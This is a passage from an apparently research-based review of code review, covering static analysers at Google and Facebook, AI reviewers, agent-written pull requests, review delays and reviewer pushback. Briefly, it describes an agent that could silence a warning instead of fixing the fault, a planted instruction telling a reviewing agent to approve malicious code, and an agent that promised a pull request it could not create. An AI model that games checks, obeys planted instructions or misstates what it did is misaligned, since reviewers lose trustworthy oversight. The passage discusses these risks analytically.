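| Analysers | about 30 | 146 |
| Versions or changes analysed per day | 31,000 | about 50,000 |
| "Please fix" clicks per day | 716 | more than 5,000 |
| "Not useful" clicks per day | 48 | 250 |

Authors were also applying about 3,000 automatic fixes a day by 2018, so the formula gives a not-useful rate of about 3 percent for Tricorder as a whole.

After Tricorder began flagging one kind of redundant C++ code, the number of instances in Google's codebase fell sharply. Developers stopped writing it and removed it from code they weren't otherwise changing.

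### Effective false positives

People who write analysers call a warning a false positive if it reports a fault that doesn't exist. Google instead counts effective false positives, which are warnings that developers see but don't act on. These include correct warnings that developers do nothing about because they don't understand them, but not incorrect warnings where developers make the suggested edit anyway because it makes the code clearer.

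One check flagged calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer reported a correct warning as a mistake. The function accepted only one kind of placeholder, and the developers were using others. The team rewrote the warning to explain this, and the complaints stopped.

Google allows up to 10 percent effective false positives for warnings shown during review. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* says its first author chose this number somewhat arbitrarily, though companies with similar systems use the same limit.

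The not-useful rate is only a rough measure of effective false positives, because developers can ignore a warning without clicking anything. Suppose an analyser posts 100 warnings. Reviewers click "Please fix" on 27 and "Not useful" on three, and everyone ignores the other 70. The not-useful rate is 10 percent, but 73 percent of the warnings are effective false positives. The rate can also overstate effective false positives, since many authors fix problems before a reviewer sees them, without clicking anything. Google couldn't tell how many warnings people had looked at, so the low rates show that Tricorder seldom annoyed developers enough to complain, but not that developers acted on nine warnings out of ten.

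### The same analysis at two different times

There was an even clearer case of developers ignoring warnings at Facebook. Its static analyser, Infer, can follow a value through several procedures to find a crash whose cause is far from the line that fails. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) explains that the company first ran Infer nightly on all the code for its Android app. The Infer team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, even though the team thought fewer than 20 percent of the reports were false.

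The team then ran Infer on each change as it went into review and posted the results as comments. Developers fixed more than 70 percent of the issues.

Facebook's developers gave two reasons for the difference. A report about old code interrupts their current work, and they have to recall how that code works before they can fix it. During review, they are already thinking about the code. A report from the nightly run might also reach someone who had nothing to do with the problem, whereas a comment on a change usually reaches the person who caused it. Comments also need to arrive before the review ends. Infer takes about 15 to 20 minutes to check a change but can take over an hour to check a whole program.

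Timing probably doesn't explain the whole difference. During review, Infer normally reports only the issues that a change introduces, while the nightly run covered all the existing code. If Google's experience is a guide, many of the older issues weren't worth fixing. The nightly figure also comes from only 20 to 30 issues, but a rise from almost zero to more than 70 percent is too large to be chance.

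Facebook accepts more false alarms for security problems because a missed security problem can do a lot of harm. Its security analyser, Zoncolan, sends its results to a security engineer as well, who decides whether to comment on the change. Facebook credits Zoncolan with detecting 43.3 percent of its severe security bugs.

### What the tools leave for reviewers

Singh, Sekar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating How Static Analysis Tools Can Reduce Code Review Effort*, tested how many review comments a tool could have made instead of reviewers. They compared 274 human comments on 92 pull requests from 23 popular Java projects with the output of PMD, a widely used static analyser, on the same files. PMD raised the same issue as the reviewer in 43 cases, or 15.7 percent. Four new rules, covering issues such as indentation and leftover code, could have dealt with another 17 percent.

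But PMD produced 735 warnings in all, so an author would have had to read about 17 to prevent one comment. Some of the other warnings may have been correct, since reviewers don't mention everything they notice. The result also depends on the projects' existing checks, because a linter that authors already use removes the easiest problems before review.

Results are similar for comments about code that is hard to understand. *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews* (2024) found that four linters could detect 89 of 323 such problems, or 28 percent. Some of the rest needed only a new linter rule, while others required knowing what the code was for.

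Mehrpour and LaToza (2023), in *Can static analysis tools find more defects?*, examined 1,323 defects that reviewers had pointed out, counting maintainability issues but not documentation. They found that static analysis could in principle detect 76 percent. This is an upper limit because it assumes that people write and maintain every useful rule, including rules specific to a project. The remaining 24 percent needed human judgement, such as noticing that a constant's name doesn't match how the program uses it.

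These studies measure what a tool could have reported. They don't show whether reviewers write fewer comments once a project adopts one, or whether they use the time they save to look for deeper faults. Some evidence suggests that tools help. Mehrpour and LaToza cite a study by Panichella and others, which found that static analysis tools speed up review. Most Google changes get no comments, which would fit this too, but their very small size could also explain it.

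### Checks on agent-written changes

Static analysis works just as well on agent-written changes, since an unused variable is the same fault whoever wrote it. An agent can also run the checks before asking for a review. Singh and colleagues wanted human contributors to do this, but sorting through 735 warnings to prevent 43 comments is tedious for a person, and an agent can do it with little human effort.

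Agents could also work through lists like the one Facebook's developers ignored, since they don't lose their train of thought when they switch tasks. Developers seem willing to accept fixes for old code if somebody else does the work. When Google sent its developers ready-made fixes, 57 percent were happy to get them, 41 percent were neutral and 2 percent were negative. But somebody still has to review each fix, so a team would need to leave out bugs that aren't worth the reviewer's time.

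Agents could make it harder to tell which warnings are useful. Tricorder's team learns that a check is poor when developers complain about it. An agent that obeys every warning would never complain, so a pointless check would appear useful while causing needless edits. An agent could also silence a warning without fixing the fault, for example by turning off the check for that line. Teams can guard against both problems by reading a sample of the warnings, as Google does before it launches an analyser, and by having reviewers look at any check an agent turns off.

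### Comments written by AI

AI models can comment on problems that are hard to express as a fixed rule. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) describes AutoCommenter, a Google tool that uses machine learning to predict which of the company's written best practices a piece of code violates. Three of the researchers, each with more than ten years' experience building static analysis tools, judged that 33 of the 50 practices the tool flagged most often were beyond traditional static analysis. For example, a linter can easily check whether a function has documentation, but not whether the documentation is clear.

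This shows that AutoCommenter attempts things that linters can't do, but not that its comments are correct. One way to judge AI comments is by how often people act on them. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that people adopted 16.6 percent of AI agents' code suggestions, far below the 70 percent fix rate for Infer's reports. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because any edit that removes an Infer warning counts as a fix. But even if half of the unused suggestions led to some other fix, more than 40 percent of all suggestions would be effective false positives, over four times Google's limit.

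AI reviewers also raise different issues from people. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) compared four automated review tools with human reviewers and found that the tools' comments had a different mix of categories, such as security, efficiency and documentation. The tools were also better at catching the issues that human reviewers had raised in some categories than in others. A team that adds an AI reviewer may catch problems that its human reviewers miss. If it replaces its human reviewers, it could lose some of the comments they would have made.

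### The case for ending human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary for most changes. He says agents can find defects, enforce standards, pass on knowledge and keep a team aware of changes more cheaply than people can. He also thinks having people review agents' code won't work, because they can't keep up and will approve whatever looks correct. He wants independent agents to review most changes but, despite his title, would keep human review for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

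Some of the sources he cites don't support his claims:

- He cites the 2018 study of review at Google for the claim that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review. Sadowski and colleagues actually reported an average of 3.2 hours a week, which is 8 percent of a 40-hour week.
- He cites the same study for the claim that reviewing is one of the least enjoyable parts of the job. The survey asked authors about having their code reviewed, and 24 of the 44 agreed that it had been a good use of their time for a particular change, while six disagreed.
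- He cites Czerwonka and colleagues when he says that people approve agents' code without really examining it. Their paper dates from 2015, before coding agents existed.
- He also relies on them to say that human reviewers are unreliable at catching deep bugs, but their figures are shares of comments, not detection rates.
- He attributes four goals of review to Bacchelli and Bird but leaves out finding a better solution.

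Monperrus offers weak evidence that agents review as well as people. He says that one system's comments were comparable to those of trained reviewers on a significant fraction of the test cases, but drops this qualification in his main argument. That system dates from 2022, so its results are of little use for judging current agents, which are probably much better. He also cites agents' high scores on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, but these measure how well agents write fixes that pass tests, not how well they find faults in someone else's change. He acknowledges that models may share blind spots and recommends using several different models, but this helps only with the blind spots they don't share.

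His point about scale is more convincing. One developer submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, more than any colleague could properly read. Many projects already seem to choose what to read. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects that merged some agent changes without review skipped review for far more test changes than bug fixes.

Monperrus says that human review already costs more than it is worth for most changes, but he doesn't estimate how many defects people catch after an agent has reviewed the code. In the earlier example, where one review in 40 catches a 60-hour defect, each hour of human review saves an hour and a half. If an agent reviews the change first and catches a third of those defects, an hour of human review saves only an hour, which just breaks even. If the agent catches three-quarters, it saves about 22 minutes. But in a payment system with 600-hour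 defects, human review would even then save nearly four hours per hour spent. Reserving people for risky changes therefore makes sense if agents catch most of what people would. These figures leave out any other benefits of human review.

Monperrus also recommends agent review to open-source projects that have too few maintainers. These projects accept changes from strangers, and he acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions in the code telling the reviewing agent to approve it. He says nobody has a complete defence against this. These projects could still use agents to comment on strangers' changes, but a person should approve each change.

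## How long reviews take and what speeds them up

Google's automatic checks finish within minutes, but the author of a change then has to wait for a person. Three measures describe this delay. Time to first response is the time from sending the change until a reviewer comments or approves. Time to approval also starts when the change is sent, but it ends when a reviewer accepts the change, so it includes the time the author takes to answer comments. The third measure is the time between approval and merging, which researchers miss if they stop measuring at approval.

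Suppose an author sends a change at 10 on Monday morning. A reviewer comments at 2 in the afternoon, the author uploads a revision at 9 on Tuesday, the reviewer approves it at 11, and the author merges it at 4. The time to first response is 4 hours, the time to approval is 25 hours, and the change waits 5 more hours to merge. If the reviewer spent 20 minutes reading, reading twice as fast would save 10 minutes out of 30 hours.

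### Times before coding agents

Sadowski and colleagues compared Google's median with earlier figures from Microsoft, AMD and Chromium OS. The table adds the inspections at Lucent that Porter and colleagues studied.

| Where | Median time for the whole review |
|---|---|
| Lucent, inspections in the 1990s | 10 days |
| Microsoft SQL Server | 19.8 hours |
| Microsoft Office | 18.9 hours |
| AMD | 17.5 hours |
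| Chromium OS | 15.7 hours |
| Microsoft Bing | 14.7 hours |
| Google | under 4 hours |

These hours include nights, so a change sent at 5 p.m. and approved at 9 a.m. the next day counts as 16 hours. Medians of 15 to 20 hours therefore suggest that a typical change finished review by the next working day, while changes at Google often finished the same day. Sadowski and colleagues think Google is faster because it expects quick answers and usually needs only one reviewer. Its changes are also smaller.

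Some of the gap may come from measurement. Microsoft's CodeFlow doesn't reliably record when a review ends, and one person closed thousands of old reviews within minutes. The researchers treated the last comment or approval as the end, so a late comment could make a finished review look longer than it was. Another study put Microsoft's median time to approval at 24 hours.

Developers at Google waited a median of less than an hour for the first response to a small change and about 5 hours for a very large one. The median for the whole review was under four hours, but during the week they committed only 70 percent of changes within 24 hours of sending them out.

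Reviewers spend much less time working on a change than the change spends waiting for approval, even at Google. The median developer there spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing about four changes, or roughly 40 minutes on each. That figure comes from logs covering five weeks in late 2016, in which the researchers grouped each person's actions on a change into sessions that ended after ten minutes without activity. Open-source developers reported 6.4 hours a week in a survey, but they were estimating their own time, and Google's logs would miss time spent thinking about a change away from the screen.

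### What holds a change up

In *Appendix to Code Reviewing in the Trenches* (2016), Greiler, Bird and colleagues describe sitting with four Microsoft teams for about a week each, interviewing 18 developers and surveying 4,300 others, of whom 911 replied. The biggest challenge for code authors was getting feedback in time. One developer said he usually reminded the reviewer after about a day, then knocked on the reviewer's office door half a day later.

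Authors also struggled to find suitable, willing reviewers, especially if they were new and didn't know who owned the code. In the survey, 39 percent of respondents reviewed code at least once a day, but a quarter had done at most one review in the previous week. Even a simple change may wait for days if its author picks one of these infrequent reviewers. People who answered a survey on code review probably review more than their colleagues, so the true share of infrequent reviewers may be higher.

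Authors cause delays too. Greiler and colleagues watched a reviewer who wanted to ask why a change needed a certain piece of code, but the author was working from home that day. Interviewees at Google blamed delays on the distance between offices and between teams. They also said reviewers may give a change the wrong priority if they don't know whether it fixes an urgent production problem or just adds something nice to have.

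Many other causes are outside the author's control. In *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022), Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi listed 29 factors that earlier researchers had linked to how long GitHub pull requests take to merge. They judged that an author could reasonably influence only eight, including the size of the change and the length of its description. The rest included the number of other open pull requests, the speed of the automated tests, and whether the author was a core member of the project. Baysal and colleagues also found that reviewers' workload and the author's experience mattered, as well as patch size, in the browser engines WebKit and Blink.

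The wait after approval depends partly on the tool. Gerrit by default starts merging an approved change automatically, whereas on GitHub and Phabricator somebody has to merge it. In another 2022 study, *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging*, Kudrjavets and other colleagues examined about half a million reviews on Gerrit and Phabricator and estimated that shortening this wait could speed up Phabricator reviews by 29 to 63 percent. Automatic merging would remove only the idle time, because authors may still need to resolve conflicts with other people's edits or investigate failing tests.

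### Whether small changes merge faster

Many projects tell authors to keep changes small, partly to get them through review sooner. Under Google's guidelines, 100 lines is reasonable and 1,000 is too large. Kudrjavets and colleagues tested whether smaller changes merge sooner, using 845,316 merged pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects, ten for each of ten programming languages. They excluded pull requests that merged instantly, which probably had no real review. The median pull request changed 22 lines and took about 17 hours to merge.

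The researchers ranked the pull requests by size and by time to merge, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean they matched exactly, and 0 would mean they had no consistent connection. The correlation was 0.26 overall and ranged from 0.20 for TypeScript to 0.37 for Python. Size and time to merge also had little connection in reviews on Gerrit and Phabricator, and the researchers concluded that small changes do not merge faster.

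Change size is only weakly connected to review time, mainly because reading takes up so little of the total. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer needs half an hour longer for a 110-line change than for a 10-line one. That is about 3 percent of a 17-hour wait, so a reviewer's day off or a long queue easily hides it. Who runs the project can also matter more than size. Pull requests in projects owned by companies such as Microsoft and Facebook had a median of 43 lines, against 20 in other projects, yet they merged sooner.

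Earlier studies disagreed about patch size partly because they timed different things. Kudrjavets and colleagues cite a study of the Linux kernel in which a patch's size was related to how long its review took, but not to how long it then waited for integration. Size could therefore be related to review time but only weakly to total time.

Even so, the data don't fully support the claim that small changes "do not merge faster". The correlation was positive in all ten languages, so larger pull requests did tend to take somewhat longer, and Google's reviewers responded to small changes much sooner. The study also compares different pull requests, so it can't show what would happen if an author split one. Many small pull requests may be typo fixes from strangers, which busy maintainers may put off. Splitting a 300-line change into three parts that depend on one another might even lengthen the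 wait, since each part needs its own response. Small changes are still worthwhile for other reasons, but the evidence that they save time is modest.

### Reminding people to review

In *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023) surveyed 39 people in industry and 36 in open source. Both groups thought quick reactions from colleagues and tools were very important, and they chose time to merge as the main measure to improve. They disagreed about whether working faster would help their careers. With only 75 respondents, the survey is better evidence of what people want than of how long most developers are willing to wait.

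In *Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale*, Shan, Sukhdeo and colleagues (2022) compared developers' satisfaction at Meta with how long their own reviews took. About 85 percent of developers were satisfied with the time their changes spent in review. Satisfaction was most closely linked to the slowest quarter of a developer's reviews, which lasted more than a day. A company that lowers its median review time from four hours to three may therefore not improve satisfaction if the same changes still get stuck.

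The Meta team built a program that finds changes nobody has acted on for 24 hours, predicts which invited reviewer is most likely to respond, and reminds that person. In a randomised experiment with more than 30,000 engineers, the reminders cut time in review by 6.8 percent and time to first response by 9.9 percent. The reduction in time in review only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), so the true effect could be quite small.

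Microsoft reported a much larger effect. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) describes a service that predicts how long a pull request should take and sends a reminder once it is overdue. Before sending one, the service checks whether people are still working on the change and whether the author or a reviewer is holding it up, so that it can remind the right person. In an evaluation of the reminders on 8,500 pull requests, completion time fell by more than 60 percent.

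The two results are closer than they look. Microsoft's percentage covers only pull requests that were already late and got a reminder, while Meta's average includes many changes that never needed one. If changes late enough for a reminder take up a fifth of all review time, a 35 percent saving on each would lower the total by 7 percent. Reminders shorten delays caused by forgetting, so they should help least where reviewers have more changes than they can read.

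Faster reviews could be more careless, so Meta uses guard measures, which it watches for harm while trying to improve something else. One is the time reviewers spend looking at a change, which should fall if people start approving without reading. That time didn't change significantly in Meta's experiment with naming individual reviewers, though this is only weak evidence about missed defects.

### How people treated pull requests from bots

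Bots were opening pull requests before coding agents existed. The best-known are dependency updaters, which propose newer versions of the libraries a project uses. In *Bots Don't Mind Waiting, Do They?*, Wyrich, Ghit and colleagues (2021) compared how maintainers on GitHub treated pull requests from bots and from people. Bots opened about a third of all pull requests. Projects merged 37 percent of these, compared with 73 percent of those from people. People also took longer to respond to and merge bots' pull requests, even though these contained fewer changes on average.

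Bots' changes wait longer than people's even though they are smaller, which is further evidence that size doesn't determine the wait. A dependency update often has no deadline, and no colleague will follow up on it. The low merge rate may also reflect how the bots work, since an updater can replace its own pull request when a newer version comes out. These figures therefore don't show that maintainers thought nearly two-thirds of the updates were bad.

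Coding agents usually have a developer behind them who wants the result, so their pull requests should be less likely to sit ignored. This holds on GitHub, where Agarwal and colleagues found that the median time to merge was lower for agents' pull requests than for people's in every month they studied. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* also reports faster merging for agents, with Codex the fastest, but the overall difference was negligible.

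Fast merging doesn't necessarily mean fast review, however, because a project can merge changes without reviewing them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that pull requests people made with AI help closed faster than those made by people alone or by AI alone. Of those that were merged, 79 percent had received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Developers who owned little or none of the code had AI-assisted work merged faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, while the opposite was true for work without AI. Time to merge for agent-written changes should therefore be reported together with the review rate.

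### When one company doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on how agents affect review times comes from one software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year with AI. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code.

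| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its early-2025 level. AI may not have caused all of that, since developers chose when to start using it and how much. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, they got a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work to reach the target.

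The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. One would expect this if careful review takes a fixed amount of time and people can't easily find more.

He and colleagues then compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the goal was set, the AI-authored ones took about 3 percent less time to write, from the first saved edit to the opening of the pull request. They waited about 15 percent longer for a human response and then took about 20 percent longer to close. The whole process, including the writing, took 22 percent longer. Reviewers left 9 percent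 more comments on them but didn't ask for more rounds of revision. The labelled pull requests may be harder in ways that line counts don't capture, so AI authorship may not explain the whole delay.

Delays across the company peaked in 2025, when the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours. That figure fell in early 2026 because more pull requests skipped human review. Among those that did get a human-written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026, still longer than the 63 hours before the surge.

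### Whether quality held up

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one (reverts) fell slightly. Developers weren't significantly more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues also describe the share of pull requests that merged as flat, although it gradually fell from 91 to 85 percent.

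Reverts are a weak test because they catch only faults that somebody notices soon and can remove by undoing a whole change. Reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, but their share of pull requests fell because other pull requests grew faster. The revert rate also misses code that works today but will be hard to modify next year, which is what most review comments are about. The result makes a disaster in the first ten months unlikely, but it doesn't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary.

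### Longer conversations about agents' code

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* is the source of the widely repeated claim that human reviewers need 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code. The paper covers 278,790 conversations, each beginning with a comment on particular lines of a pull request, but only 6,519 involved a person reviewing an agent's code. A "round" is a comment, and conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments. An 11.8 percent increase brings that to about 1.97, or one extra comment in every five conversations.

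This doesn't conflict with He and colleagues' finding that AI-authored pull requests went through no more rounds, because they counted review rounds for the whole pull request. Part of the 11.8 percent may also arise because agents tend to reply to reviewers' comments, while a human author can fix the line without replying. Two-thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued past the reviewer's first turn.

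Some of the extra comments are wasted effort. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate pull request, and the agent offered to create one. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it couldn't create pull requests. Rahman and colleagues' respondents wanted contributors who answer questions, but a quick reply like that only adds to the reviewer's work.

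The older times to approval include the time human authors took to answer comments between other tasks. In the Monday example, the author took 19 of the 25 hours to revise the change. An agent that revised it within minutes could have had approval that afternoon, if the reviewer came back as quickly as before. Approval times for agents' changes should therefore be shorter than the older medians even when reviewers are no faster, and a team that compares the two may wrongly credit its reviewers with the time the agent saved.

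Time to first response is a fairer comparison because it excludes the time the author takes to reply. Waiting for that response doesn't affect the agent, but the developer who invoked it may have moved on and forgotten the details by the time a reviewer asks about them. She may also have started more agents, whose changes will join the same reviewer's queue.

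## Tone, disagreement and reluctance to reject

Reviews are often slow because people are busy, but a reviewer can also delay a change on purpose. Sadowski and colleagues interviewed Google employees, who described reviewers dragging out a review or withholding approval to make someone else change their behaviour, which the researchers called a problem of power. The interviewees also mentioned tone, since authors can be sensitive about comments on their code. The interviews can't show how often any of this happens.

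### How often authors feel pushback

In *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review* (2020), Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues tried to measure pushback at Google. They defined it as the perception, by the author of a change, of unnecessary interpersonal conflict while a reviewer is blocking that change. A reviewer who refuses a faulty change and explains why isn't pushing back in this sense unless the author feels the refusal was personal.

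The researchers interviewed 14 developers for an hour each. The first seven were mostly white, male and senior, so the researchers rewrote their invitation. The next seven were all women and included more junior developers. All 14 found review helpful, but they also described feeling shock, frustration and sometimes shame after aggressive comments. Some had asked a manager to step in, and some had stopped sending changes to the reviewer who made the comments.

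In a follow-up survey, 1,317 developers completed the first part. Eighty-seven percent were at least moderately satisfied with code review, but 57 percent had a bad experience with it at least once a quarter. The survey didn't define a bad experience. When developers volunteered examples of problems, the most common was excessive delay, so most of these experiences probably involved no conflict.

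The better estimate comes from 606 authors who each rated one of their own changes on five feelings. The researchers deliberately included many reviews that seemed likely to have gone badly, then weighted the answers to represent ordinary changes. The table gives the weighted rates, as well as the rates for reviews that triggered none of three warning signals in Google's logs and for those that triggered all three.

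| What the author felt | All changes, weighted | No signals | All three signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 3% | 1% | 27% |
| Interpersonal conflict | 2% | 0% | 22% |
| Reviewer withheld approval too long | 5% | 4% | 27% |
| Reviewer asked for too many changes | 2% | 1% | 16% |
| Reluctance to submit similar changes | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| At least one of these | 11% | 7% | 49% |

The 11 percent figure probably describes all changes, although the paper's text applies it to changes with no signals, for which its table gives 7 percent. The researchers warned that some respondents may have avoided criticising colleagues, which would make all the figures too low. Even so, conflict was rare. At a rate of 2 percent, a median developer at Google, who writes about three changes a week, would encounter it about three times a year.

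### Three signals in the logs

The signals are the levels that only about one review in ten reaches:

- nine batches of comments sent by the author or the reviewers (rounds of review);
- 48 minutes of active work by the reviewers;
- 112 minutes of active work by the author between requesting review and merging, which the researchers called shepherding.

The median change took three rounds, four minutes of reviewing and 13 minutes of shepherding.

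For frustration, the signals had a recall of 98 percent, meaning that almost every frustrating review in the sample had at least one signal. Their precision was 11 percent, so only about one in nine of the reviews they flagged had frustrated its author. The high recall partly reflects the sample, which the researchers had chosen so that four-fifths of the reviews had a signal. Flagging four-fifths of the reviews at random would have caught about 80 percent of the frustrating ones.

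Suppose the signals flag a fifth of all changes at Google. Out of 1,000 changes, they would flag 200. At the survey's rates, 22 of those would have frustrating reviews, as would eight of the other 800. The signals would then catch 22 of the 30 frustrating reviews, or 73 percent. Egelman and colleagues also expected lower recall and higher precision in everyday use.

The number of rounds mattered most. The odds that the author was frustrated were 21 times as high for a review with many rounds and a long reviewing time as for one with no signals. When reviewing and shepherding both took a long time but there were few rounds, authors were no more likely than usual to report pushback. They apparently don't mind a lot of work if the reviewer asks for it all at once. Reviewers should therefore send their objections together when they can, although some problems only become visible after the author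 fixes others.

Developers also volunteered 210 examples of reviews with problems. Besides delays, they often complained about nitpicking (57 reviews) and confrontational comments (45). The causes they gave included style preferences that no guideline required, reviewers who didn't know the code, and requests without a reason. One change author wrote that code owners "use their privilege to force making unnecessary change". These are only the change authors' accounts, and a reviewer might remember the same request as necessary.

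The researchers said the signals were too imprecise to use for reporting people to managers. They suggested a bot that would tell both parties their review was unusually long and propose a conversation or another expert's opinion. A third person would probably recognise the problem, since developers who had no part in a review noticed pushback in patterns similar to those of the author of the change.

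In *Destructive Criticism in Software Code Review Impacts Inclusion*, Gunawardena, Devine and colleagues (2022) found that 22 percent of developers reported receiving inconsiderate criticism, but only 1 percent reported giving it. For vague criticism, 55 percent reported receiving it and 27 percent reported giving it. A few reviewers may write most of the inconsiderate comments, or many may not realise how their comments sound. Women considered destructive criticism less appropriate than men did and reported less motivation after it, so the same number of harsh comments could affect women more.

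### Who receives more pushback

Google's researchers later used the three measures to compare groups of engineers. They analysed more than two million reviews, from the first half of 2019, of changes by over 30,000 authors in the United States. They counted a review as high in pushback if it was long on all three measures. Their model adjusted for the size of the change, the author's seniority and time at Google, the number of reviewers and several other factors.

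| Author | Odds of high pushback | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.21 times | men |
| Black engineers | 1.54 times | White engineers |
| Asian engineers | 1.42 times | White engineers |
| Hispanic or Latino engineers | 1.15 times | White engineers |
| Aged 60 or over | more than 3 times | aged 18 to 24 |

These are odds, and high pushback is uncommon. If 3 percent of men's changes met high pushback, odds 1.21 times as high would mean that about 3.6 percent of women's changes did.

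The researchers also estimated the extra time involved. They predicted how many rounds each change would have taken if its author had been a White man, subtracted that from the modelled number for the actual author, and converted the extra rounds into time. The total was 1,050 engineer hours a day, or about 4 percent of the time that engineers spend responding to reviewers. That averages about two minutes a day for each author in the data, but only some of them spend the extra time. The researchers advised caution with the estimate.

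The differences are consistent with bias, but the data can't establish it. The researchers had no measure of code quality. They had also predicted that Asian engineers, whom stereotypes about programming favour, would receive less pushback than White engineers, but they found the opposite. They suggested that some of these Asian engineers might find it harder to defend a change in a second language.

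The measure of pushback is another weakness. About half of the surveyed authors whose reviews were long on all three measures reported none of the five feelings. In the logs, high pushback was more likely when a change had extra reviewers or needed approval from an expert in the language's conventions, but neither factor predicted any of the feelings in the survey. The survey was much smaller and could have missed a modest effect. Still, some of the pushback identified from the logs is probably just long review, which may be good mentoring. The gaps between groups are therefore better evidence of unequal review effort than of unequal hostility.

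### Women's pull requests on GitHub

Earlier evidence of bias came from open-source projects. Terrell and colleagues (2017) found that projects accepted women's pull requests at a higher rate overall than men's. But among outsiders to a project, women whose gender was identifiable had a lower acceptance rate than men, according to Egelman and colleagues' summary of the study.

The contrast makes it hard to argue that women's code was simply worse, but the study has the usual limits of repository data. Contributors choose whether to show a name and photograph, and those who do may differ in other ways from those who don't. They also choose which changes to attempt, so a higher acceptance rate could reflect more careful contributors or easier tasks. Neither problem rules out bias. The result also can't be used to estimate the size of any bias inside a company, where author and reviewer usually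 know each other and, at Google, almost every reviewed change is eventually merged.

### Hiding the author's name

If reviewers respond to who wrote a change, hiding the name should help. In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues tested this at Google in early 2019 with a browser extension that removed authors' names from the review tool and from email. Three hundred engineers used it for 5,217 reviews, while 95 others, assigned at random, reviewed as usual.

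With names hidden, reviewers in ordinary reviews still guessed the author correctly 77 percent of the time, usually because they recognised the part of the codebase or the kind of work, or because the author had contacted them. In reviews for Google's language certification, where the software assigns a reviewer at random, they guessed correctly only 5 percent of the time. Hiding names therefore works best when the reviewer doesn't know the author.

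Reviewers and the comparison group both spent more time on each change during the experiment, with no significant difference between the two. Hiding names did not make changes more likely to need undoing later. Afterwards, though, 36 percent of reviewers said anonymity had slowed them down, while 5 percent said it had made them faster. Thirty-one percent thought it had made their reviews fairer, 1 percent thought it had made them less fair, and 66 percent saw no effect.

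These results suggest that anonymity would not badly disrupt engineering work, at least where most reviewers can guess the author anyway. The experiment was too small to test for bias. Anonymity did make it harder to talk outside the review tool, which Egelman's interviewees had done to settle disputes. Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommended showing the author's time zone, letting reviewers reveal the name when they need it, and revealing it to everyone after the review.

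### Approving a change despite doubts

Reviewers can also be too accommodating. This is harder to study than pushback, because a reviewer who approves a change against her better judgement leaves the same record as one who found nothing wrong.

Most changes at Google get no comment beyond the approval, and reviewers spent 14 seconds or less on a tenth of reviews. The size of the changes may partly explain this, since 36 percent have fewer than ten changed lines. When Sadowski and colleagues asked authors about the amount of feedback on a recent change, 34 of 43 chose the middle of the scale, four thought there was too little and five too much. But authors who wanted their code merged may not have minded if reviewers left out a few objections. The rise in comment-free approvals at the company that doubled its output also seems to come more from a lack of time than from a fear of conflict.

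Some evidence suggests that reviewers defer to senior colleagues. In Google's logs, senior authors were less likely to receive high pushback than entry-level ones. Senior authors may write better changes, or reviewers may let more pass. One code author in Egelman and colleagues' survey described a reviewer who kept demanding a change until a more senior, male engineer stepped in. The code author thought the reviewer was wrong, but a correct objection could be dropped in the same way. In Murphy-Hill and colleagues' experiment, participants said that hiding names reduced the focus on power dynamics between author and reviewer, but the experiment did not measure whether reviewers raised more objections.

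Fear of conflict could affect whom authors choose as reviewers. Authors at Google pick their own reviewers, and some of Egelman's interviewees avoided people who had given them pushback. If many authors do this, demanding reviewers will receive fewer changes and lenient ones more, even if no reviewer approves a change she doubts. Reviewers who notice the pattern have a reason to soften their objections. None of these studies measured how often authors avoid reviewers for this reason.

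The most direct evidence comes from *Plausible Is Not Enough*, where a fifth of respondents said they would approve a human-written change and record their remaining doubts. That can be sensible if the risk is small, and these reviewers are at least open about their doubts. People who approve silently to avoid an argument are unlikely to say so in a survey. A better test would be a seeded-defect experiment in which some reviewers believe the author is a senior colleague and others believe the author is a newcomer.

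### Saying no to an agent

Some of these pressures disappear when an agent writes the code. An agent doesn't take offence, lose motivation when its change is rejected, or avoid a strict reviewer next time. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Steinmacher and others in which about 30 percent of human contributors whose pull requests were rejected said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged further contributions.

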